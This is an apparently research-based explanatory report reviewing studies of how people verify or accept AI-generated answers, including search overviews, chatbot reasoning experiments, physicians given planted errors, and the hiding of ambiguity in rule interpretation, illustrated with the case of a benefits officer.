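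The AI Mode group made even fewer outside clicks, averaging 0.36 per search across all searches, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. AI Mode users also rated their satisfaction and the quality of information more than a point lower. Many people dropped out of this group or got around the redirection, so Agarwal and Sen treat its results as exploratory.

The trial shows that a summary reduces visits to sources, but not that it leaves people worse informed, because it did not measure whether they ended up with correct answers. It also covered ordinary desktop browsing, where most questions probably had low stakes. Someone about to refuse a stranger's benefits claim may well behave differently.

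Earlier data from the Pew Research Center show a similar pattern. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, when only about 18% of searches produced an overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without.

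These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query and for differences between people. But the study was observational, and questions that produce overviews may be easier to settle. The researchers collected the results pages in April, so some may differ from the pages people saw in March.

Both studies suggest that linking to sources does little by itself to get people to open them. In the Pew data, people clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. In Agarwal and Sen's later trial, these citations drew about 8% of all clicks. A cited source is only one click away, so effort alone is unlikely to explain why so few people open one. They may feel that the matter is clear, as Nguyen's hypothesis would predict, or they may correctly judge that a simple question, such as how long a film runs, needs no further research.

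### Why a missing click is not a missing check

Clicks are even rarer with chatbots. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined the desktop browsing of a large panel of US households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. Users went from ChatGPT to an outside website in 5.4% of sessions, while 31.1% of Google queries led to an outside visit. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never detectably followed a link from it, compared with 9.6% for Google.

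The comparison is uneven, because a ChatGPT session can be a long conversation while a Google query is a single search. People also have no reason to visit a website in many sessions, such as when they want help with a poem. The gap was still about 29 percentage points when the researchers compared the two services within the same households and adjusted for week-to-week changes.

People may have checked some of the 94.6% of ChatGPT's answers that had no recorded visit. Shi and colleagues note that a session may lack a recorded visit because the answer was satisfactory, the person gave up, or the record of where a visit came from was missing. Browsing data also omit checks made offline, such as when the officer phones the applicant or consults a printed copy of the regulation. In the Pew data, leaving the browser for five seconds counted as ending the session, so an officer who switched to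 a saved PDF of the regulation would appear to have stopped searching.

People may also check the evidence before they get the answer. Iannelli and Ai followed people in the United States and Great Britain in February 2026 and recorded when they used chatbots, search engines and other websites. In 18.3% of sessions involving a chatbot, people visited other sites only before using it, and in 10.5% they did so only afterwards. In another 37.1%, they visited other sites both before and after the conversation, or during it. An officer who reads the regulation and then asks the assistant to summarize it has seen the evidence without clicking on anything in the answer.

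In the same data, about 34.1% of chatbot sessions involved no other recorded web activity, compared with 19.5% of the same people's search sessions. Iannelli and Ai warn that the absence of other activity doesn't mean the person's question was resolved, and timing alone can't show that two visits concerned the same task. Both work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in AI search, and they did not disclose the size of the panel.

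Clicks can also overstate how often people check an answer, because people open pages to buy things, to read more about something they already believe, or by accident. Clicks are better treated as a rough sign of whether people see sources at all than as a count of checks.

Studies based on closer observation suggest that checking does decline. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) classified people's actions as they looked for information, including whether they checked it against another source or their own knowledge. It recorded only seven instances of ChatGPT users checking the accuracy of information after they had selected it.

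Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models*, had 40 pairs of students research four topics, such as childhood autism and air pollution, using a different tool for each. The tools were Google, a plug-in that listed search results inside the students' chat, an assistant that answered from its training, and an assistant that searched the web and cited its sources. Both assistants made the work feel easier, and the one with citations led students to inspect the evidence less. Students wrote richer reports with Google or the plug-in, partly because web pages gave them more material to choose from. The tasks had no single right answer, so the study can't show whether less inspection led to more mistakes.

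### When an AI answer leads to more searching

An AI answer does not always end the search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment that *The Washington Post* ran on its website in October and November 2024, with 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's archive. Some saw the usual list of articles, and others also saw an AI answer above it, with links to up to five articles. The researchers classified what readers did immediately after each search.

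| Next action | Usual results | With an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the usual results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article cited in the AI answer | 0% | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

The share of sessions that ended was about 21% in both groups. It should have been higher after AI answers if they generally made people feel finished. Readers who saw an AI answer were twice as likely to search again and somewhat less likely to open an article next (46.4%, counting both kinds of article, compared with 52.9%).

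Readers opened 19% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more, so each reader opened about 5% more articles overall. In the Google trial, people did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

The setting probably contributes to this difference, though Lee and colleagues' experiment doesn't explain it. Someone who searches a newspaper's archive has usually come to read, and an answer may give them ideas about what to read next. Many people who ask Google a question only want the answer.

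A second search also isn't clear evidence of checking, because the reader may be curious or the answer may have missed the point. Each new search could bring up another AI answer, and every answer drew on the same newspaper's articles, so a reader could search five times without finding an independent source.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The newspaper did not disclose exactly how it assigned readers, the share who saw AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the main results on how much readers searched and read. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that a direct answer does not always stop people from inquiring further.

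### When searching makes beliefs less accurate

More searching does not guarantee a better conclusion. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that people who searched online to evaluate false news stories became more likely to believe them. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, 3,006 people rated recent stories, and those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true than those who did not search. Four further experiments gave consistent results.

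The quality of the search results seems to explain much of this. Aslett and colleagues found the effect mainly among people whose search engine returned low-quality information. Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but the evidence was inconsistent for true stories from mainstream sources.

Later work has qualified the finding without overturning it. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalyzed the data and concluded that how people searched mattered more than whether they searched. Because it used the same experiments, it isn't an independent replication. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Tu in which people who looked up related information about news headlines judged the headlines more accurately than people who didn't. If participants chose whether to look, those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

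A benefits officer is unlikely to come across fabricated regulations, so the 19% figure does not apply to that work. But the wording of a search can cause a similar problem. If the officer types "benefits end after 90 days abroad", the search will tend to return pages that state the 90-day limit, including the agency's own incomplete leaflet. These pages are genuine, but after reading three of them the officer may feel more confident without learning anything new about the exception.

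### A procedure for searching

These findings suggest a short procedure for anyone who already has an AI answer. Researchers have not tested it as a whole, and some steps rest on reasoning more than on experiments.

The search should start with the primary source, the document or record that settles the question. For the officer, this is the regulation, not the leaflet or a web page that explains it. An overview may link to it, but the Google and Pew data suggest that people rarely follow such links unless they have decided to beforehand. The officer should read the whole section on absences and check that the text is the version in force on the dates of the journey. A later section covers whether a cited source supports the claim beside it.

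The next step is to search for whatever would make the answer wrong. The officer may not know that a medical exception exists, so would think to search for "medical treatment" only by luck. It is easier to search the regulation for words such as "unless", "except" and "does not apply", which mark exceptions of any kind. On the web, "When can someone keep benefits after 90 days abroad?" is a better query than one that repeats the assistant's conclusion. If the assistant had said that the entitlement continues, the officer would search for the conditions that end it.

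The next step is to consult a source that is independent of the first, meaning one that could be right when the first is wrong. Suppose two sources each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 5% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases and both right in 90.25%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.3%. If the second source copies the first, they will always agree and the chance of error will still be 5%.

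The leaflet and the assistant's paragraph both leave out the medical exception, so they are wrong about the same five hospital patients, and comparing them would not reveal the error. The applicant is a better second source, though their interest in the outcome is a reason to ask for a hospital letter too. An assistant could also prompt for facts such as a hospital stay. A later section covers a trial of this approach.

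Checking a chatbot against a search engine can fail for the same reason, because the search page may show another AI summary. To avoid these summaries in a fact-checking experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) first gave participants a button that opened DuckDuckGo Lite, a search engine without them, but people in the pilot ignored it and went to Google. The study then linked the button to Google's "web" tab, which lists results without a summary. An officer who wants sources rather than a second summary can use the same tab.

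### When to stop

Before reading the assistant's answer, the officer should decide how much evidence will be enough, based on the stakes. The officer can then use that standard to decide when to end the inquiry, instead of relying on a feeling of clarity.

The checking rule from the previous section can be extended to several looks in a row. Suppose again that 5% of answers are wrong and that each look catches 60% of the errors that remain. Of 100 answers, five are wrong and the first look catches three. That leaves 97 answers that seem fine, two of which are wrong, so the chance of error has fallen to about 2.1%. In general, if the chance of error is p and a look catches a share d of errors, the chance after a look that finds nothing is

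p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The next look reduces the expected loss by pdL, where L is the loss from a wrong decision. The figures below ignore the risk that a look overturns a right answer.

| Look | Chance of error beforehand | Value if L = $1,000 | Value if L = $10,000 | Value if L = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | $30 | $300 | $3,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | $12 | $124 | $1,237 |
| 3 | 0.8% | $5 | $50 | $501 |
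| 4 | 0.3% | $2 | $20 | $201 |
| 5 | 0.1% | $1 | $8 | $81 |

If each look costs $100, the officer should not look at all when $1,000 is at stake, but should look twice for $10,000 and four times for $100,000. Raising the stakes 100 times adds only four looks because each look leaves fewer errors to find.

This assumes that each look has an independent chance of finding an error the others missed. A second leaflet with the same omission would not reveal the error, however much was at stake. Extra looks are also worth less if they can overturn right answers. If each look wrongly overturns 1% of right answers, a second look with $10,000 at stake is worth only about $27, and the officer should stop after one. Checking a source that rarely misleads, such as the text of the rule, is therefore a better use of time than collecting more sources of uncertain quality.

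Few people will do this arithmetic, but an agency can turn it into a simple standard. It might let officers accept an unchecked answer about office procedure, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. It might require them to read the regulation and ask the applicant for the missing facts before stopping payments. For a decision that could do serious harm or be hard to reverse, it might add a review by someone who starts from the file and hasn't seen the assistant's answer.

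A stopping rule applies only while the checks turn up nothing. Suppose the officer has found the medical exception and asks each applicant with a long absence why they were away. If an applicant says they were on holiday, and no other exception applies and nothing in the file contradicts them, the officer can stop. If an applicant says they were in hospital, the assistant's paragraph is probably wrong, so the officer should keep checking and ask for the letter, even after completing the planned number of checks.

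## How often people accept wrong AI answers

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. That figure doesn't show how much of the output was wrong, or whether the employees would have noticed an error. Experiments can show both, because researchers can choose which answers will be wrong and then count how many people accept them.

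### Why polished answers seem accurate

People used to judging speakers by their fluency tend to treat a language model's polished writing as a sign of accuracy too. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of research on models' false statements, calls this the "fluency heuristic". It also reports that people tend to trust an answer more when it sounds confident or is detailed.

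In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people judge the accuracy of AI answers. Participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to each answer, and called the difference the calibration gap. According to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

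The researchers also measured a "discrimination gap", which compares how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant is right 70% of the time, a user who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to check.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how much certainty the explanations expressed, then selected the results for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. Both gaps were narrower in those results for all three models. People respond to hedging, so part of the problem is that models' usual explanations leave it out.

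Better wording can help only to the extent that the model's confidence matches how likely it is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that the confidence models report has more to do with how committed they are to an answer than with whether it is correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it, and that their confidence in their own answers was less accurate. The paper therefore recommends presenting the answer as the user's. The benefits officer could paste the assistant's paragraph into a new chat and ask how likely it is to be right. This might produce a more accurate estimate, but it would not provide any new evidence.

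General warnings have a similar limit, because they don't identify which answers are wrong. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people saw a structured message about the risks of using language models for health information, and 116 saw none. Those who saw a message trusted the models less (2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13), but they felt no more or less able to decide when to rely on a model.

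### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants and secretly controlled whether a chatbot was right. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems bring a tempting wrong answer to mind. In the best-known original problem, which *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* discusses, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

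The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short rationale. People could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed their own final answers.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, the 121 people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. The 238 people with one got 71.0% right when it gave correct answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. People with a chatbot never opened the chat on nearly half of the questions, and their averages include those questions.

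When people did consult the chatbot, they usually adopted its answer, as the results of the three experiments show.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

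Shaw and Nave also pooled the three experiments with a small online replication of the first. In the pooled data, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

These rates overstate the chatbot's harm, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of by themselves. In Study 1, people got 54.2% of the questions wrong without a chatbot and 68.5% wrong when they had access to one that gave wrong answers, a difference of about 14 in every 100. Those with access opened the chat on 53% of questions. If the chatbot had no effect when they left it closed, it caused about 27 additional wrong answers for every 100 times they opened it, which is still a lot for problems that people can check with simple arithmetic.

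People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Across all questions, including those where the chatbot was wrong, they got about 51% right, compared with 46% for people without it, so their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. Confidence was not noticeably lower among people who happened to get more wrong advice.

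Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants a 30-second countdown for each question. On a question that everyone answered without the chatbot, the countdown cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not make people follow wrong advice more often in that experiment. But in the pooled analysis, when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they answered correctly only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure. Under pressure, more people rejected the bad advice but failed to work out a better answer.

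Relying on the chatbot under time pressure could also help. People with a countdown who used it at least twice got 71.3% of the questions right when its advice was correct, compared with 46.9% for people who had no countdown and worked on their own.

In Study 3, which had 450 participants, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They gave one group 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed right advice slightly more often. They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just less trusting of the chatbot.

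Payment and feedback also raised accuracy when people had no chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot gave wrong advice, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with payment and feedback, and by about 12 points in the group without them. The unaided figures are rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but there is no sign in them that motivation removed the harm.

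The experiment also doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people received both. An office could offer the money more easily than the feedback, since a benefits officer may not learn that a refusal was wrong until the applicant appeals months later, if the applicant appeals at all.

In the pooled data, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 4.4 times the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a short intelligence test, were more likely to correct wrong answers. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them better at spotting errors.

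The results also give a rough idea of how well people review AI answers when they use only their own judgment. In the checking rule given earlier, d is the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer and f is the chance that it overturns a right one. In Study 1, d was at most 20.2%, the share of wrong advice that people rejected, and f was 7.3%. Even if checking costs nothing, it reduces errors only when

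p / (1 − p) > f / d,

where p is the share of answers that are wrong. At these rates, p would have to be at least 27%. With payment and feedback, the threshold falls to about 16%. If the officer's assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who merely thinks its answers over, as these participants did, would spoil more of them than they fixed. Opening the regulation is a different kind of check, with a much better chance of finding the error.

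### When people can say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted right and wrong answers, so their experiments don't show whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured that willingness as the main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Two of them also co-wrote the paper that described epistemic passivity.

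The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that a language model trained mainly on text would probably make something up. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants never saw the model's name.

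In Study 1a, some people could send each question to the model. They suspended judgment on 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. Suspending judgment meant saying that they didn't know, leaving the answer blank or typing something meaningless. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used stored answers from the model instead. In that study, people suspended judgment on 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

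In the next three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, participants also reported how confident they were. Study 3 dropped that question, in case it had encouraged guessing, and included a reminder of the payments each time. Study 4 displayed the AI answer automatically, much as search pages do with AI overviews.

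| Study | Payments | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2 without payments, people without AI gave 28 right answers and 55 wrong ones per 100 questions, and declined to answer 17 times. People with AI gave 10 right answers and 89 wrong ones, and declined once. Of the 34 additional wrong answers, about 16 replaced an "I don't know" and about 18 replaced a right answer. People with AI still rated their confidence higher, at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

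Some of those lost right answers may not have involved much knowledge, though, because the scoring was lenient. One question asked what vehicle a character named Monica drives in an Italian comedy. The correct answer was a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, but "a car" also counted. A person who hadn't seen the film could score a point by guessing "a car" but would presumably score nothing by copying the AI's "Fiat 500". Green, brown and blue all counted for the turtle. The accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how much knowledge people gave up. The leniency doesn't affect the results on declining.

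Only about two of the AI's 18 stored answers appear to match the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so a person who copied the AI every time would get about 11% right. Without payments, people with AI got between 7% and 11% right, which suggests they followed it closely.

Small payments helped a little. Out of six questions, people asked for AI advice on about half a question fewer on average in Study 2, and about three quarters of a question fewer in Study 3. Their accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment. In Studies 3 and 4, they also declined to answer about 6 percentage points more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

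Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payments would make people more willing to decline questions, and that this effect would be weaker when AI was available. The second part failed in all three experiments. In Study 3, for example, payments raised the share of questions people declined by 8.9 points without AI and by 6.2 points with it, but the difference between those increases could easily be due to chance. In relative terms, the increase was much larger with AI, because people with AI declined so few questions to begin with. These experiments provide no good evidence that AI makes people less responsive to the cost of a mistake.

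### Whether accepting the advice was unreasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know how reliable it was. Whether they acted reasonably depends on what they had reason to believe at the time.

Many participants had probably used chatbots that answered film questions correctly. When the researchers gave the same questions to newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), all three failed on Monica's vehicle but often got the others right. Participants who expected similar accuracy from the study's model were wrong, but their expectation was reasonable. The researchers didn't tell participants after each question whether they had been right, so someone who copied six wrong answers in a row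 had no way to find out.

When no money was involved, participants also had little reason to decline, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. With the payments, answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 in that condition, so by their own estimate they should have answered. They may not have been overestimating their own knowledge. The researchers asked how confident people were in their answers, and someone who had copied an AI answer might have been reporting how often they expected AI to be right.

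The results are still worrying because few participants noticed that the answers were wrong, and those with AI lost money as a result. At the stated rates, people with AI in Study 2 lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, close to the 30 pence they earned for taking part. People without AI lost about 7 cents. They also answered too readily, since only 42% of their answers were right, but they declined to answer often enough to avoid most of the loss.

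Shaw and Nave's experiments provide stronger evidence of poor judgment, because each problem contained everything needed to check the answer. Someone who accepts "10 cents" for the ball could find the mistake by adding two prices. People who had not yet seen the chatbot make an error might reasonably have skipped the arithmetic, but that excuse is weaker for the group that received feedback. They could learn over seven questions that the chatbot was often wrong, yet they still followed 57.7% of its wrong advice. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system can be the best choice when it is more accurate than the person. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes the goal as AI that helps people when it is right and does not harm them when it is wrong.

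People accept some advice less readily than they accept AI answers. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own opinion toward an adviser's, though averaging the two would have been more accurate. But someone who has never seen *Momo* has no opinion about the turtle to start from. The difference between AI answers and other advice might therefore be smaller if people had to form their own view first.

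The benefits officer's situation differs from both experiments in ways that could raise or lower the acceptance rate. Little is at stake in film trivia, and a few cents give people little reason to be careful, while refusing a claim can cost someone their income. Professional duty might make the officer more cautious. The officer can also read the regulation, whereas Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked anything up.

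However, the officer's assistant is probably right far more often than Step 3.5 Flash was about films. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much. It might reduce them even more, just as the recruiters mentioned earlier evaluated résumés less carefully when they had a better AI.

The number of accepted errors depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how often the officer accepts a wrong answer. If 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong and the officer accepts three quarters of those, the officer will accept a wrong answer in about four of every 100 decisions. The experiments can help estimate only the second rate, because the researchers set how often the AI was wrong.

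### Whether experts do better

Experts should have more chances to notice errors because they know more about the subject. The best evidence on whether they do comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

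Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians who received unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

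These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the adjusted drop in those cases was about 28 points. The training did not make the physicians immune to the errors, but we can't tell from the trial whether it helped, because every participant had received it.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so its result combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy differed by almost 40 points between right and wrong advice, but wrong advice lowered it by only 14 points compared with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

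A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. All 72 physicians had AI training and received the flawed recommendations. Half also saw signals of how reliable each recommendation was, which raised their scores by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because everyone received the same errors, the trial does not measure how much harm the errors did, but the gain suggests that physicians without the signals missed errors they could have caught.

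Experience appears to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review cited earlier, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

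| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study measured how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, so its figures don't carry over directly to a system in clinical use.

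Other research is less consistent. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarizes a review of 45 studies in which experienced clinicians sometimes gained less from AI than junior colleagues. The review also found that clinicians may put too much trust in wrong suggestions when the system gives reasons for them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output markedly reduced the benefit.

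This may be partly because specialists already know most of what the model can tell them, which would limit how much good advice can help and give them more grounds for rejecting bad advice. A benefits officer who has handled several hospital cases would probably wonder why the assistant's paragraph doesn't mention treatment abroad. An officer with 20 years' service who had never handled one might be no more likely than a new recruit to notice the omission.

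## Weighing alternatives: methods and their results

Finding the medical exception doesn't always settle a case. Suppose another applicant spent 150 days abroad caring for a sick parent. The regulation makes an exception for people who go abroad "for medical treatment", but doesn't specify whose. The assistant replies that the exception covers only the applicant's own treatment, so the entitlement has ended.

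Before weighing this answer, the officer has to decide whether the question has one right answer or several defensible ones. "Does the regulation contain an exception?" has one right answer, which the officer can find by reading the regulation. "Does caring for a parent count as medical treatment?" may have two defensible answers, in which case someone has to choose between them and justify the choice.

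### When several answers are defensible

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model produces only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. They include both ambiguous terms, which have separate meanings, and vague terms, which have one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Medical treatment" is ambiguous here because it could mean the applicant's own treatment or a relative's. It is also vague, since driving a parent to chemotherapy seems closer to treatment than cooking their meals.

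The assistant's answer hides the wider reading, so the officer may never consider it. It also hides a value judgment, because a narrow reading saves public money and is easy to apply, while a wide one protects families in a crisis. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "normative smuggling" for cases like this, where a model's output replaces the user's own criteria and presents the result as neutral.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the word's ordinary meaning. The model answered yes, with a tidy explanation, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the underlying assumption that the word has one correct meaning for a model to find, an objection that would still apply to a more reliable model.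 Critics of this practice usually say instead that language models are too unreliable for it.

People and institutions decide what unclear terms mean all the time, and the paper accepts that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful. It argues that models are different because so many people put their questions to the same few systems, users tend to treat the output as final, and nobody can appeal against it. The point about appeals is weaker in a benefits office, where the applicant can usually appeal against a refusal. But the appeal is harder to write if the letter doesn't mention that the officer chose between two readings.

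Some apparent ambiguities also have an existing answer. The regulation may define "medical treatment" in another section, or an appeal ruling may have settled the point. The officer should look for these first. If neither exists, they can ask the assistant for the main readings, the best argument for each, and the result each would give for this applicant.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that interfaces could show such readings side by side. They also describe a content moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of a policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. The officer could try this by replacing "for medical treatment" with "to receive medical treatment" and then with "because of medical treatment". If the answer changes, the result depends on the wording, and the officer should take the question to someone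 with the authority to interpret the rule.

They also propose comparing the new case with decided ones. For example, the agency may have accepted a mother who took her child abroad for surgery but refused a man who visited an aunt in hospital. The officer would then ask which of the two the new applicant resembles more, and why.

The paper is conceptual and doesn't test these remedies. One danger is false balance, because a model asked for alternative readings will usually supply some, even when the rule is clear.

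### Recording a judgment before seeing the answer

For questions with one right answer, the simplest method is to decide before consulting the AI. The officer reads the file, writes down a provisional decision and the main reason for it, and only then opens the AI's answer.

This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first piece of information one receives. It also makes disagreement visible. Suppose the assistant is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the officer is right in 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 77 cases, and both will be wrong in only one of those. They will disagree in the other 23, and the assistant will be wrong in four of them.

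| | Cases out of 100 | Assistant wrong | Assistant's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and assistant agree | 77 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Officer and assistant disagree | 23 | 4 | 17.4% |

An officer who overruled the assistant in all 23 disagreements would be wrong 19 times. Disagreement is therefore a reason to look further rather than to prefer one's own answer. In the earlier example of the checking rule, checking was worthwhile when more than about 3.3% of answers were wrong. By that standard, the officer should check the 23 disputed cases and could accept the other 77.

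The method works only if the officer knows something. An officer who guessed would disagree with the assistant half the time, and the assistant would be wrong in 5% of those cases, the same rate as in the rest. The method also fails if the officer and the assistant overlook the same exception, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments to test whether it matters if people see AI advice before or after making their own judgment. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony and judged whether defendants were guilty. Some saw an assessment from a supposed AI system before judging, and others judged first. The assessment fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people less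 accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging.

Agudo and colleagues modeled their task on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and click one button to confirm it or another to modify it, so they never have to state a view of their own. The researchers cite reports that officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't show how many wrong ratings officials accepted, because the 3.2% also covers low-risk ratings.

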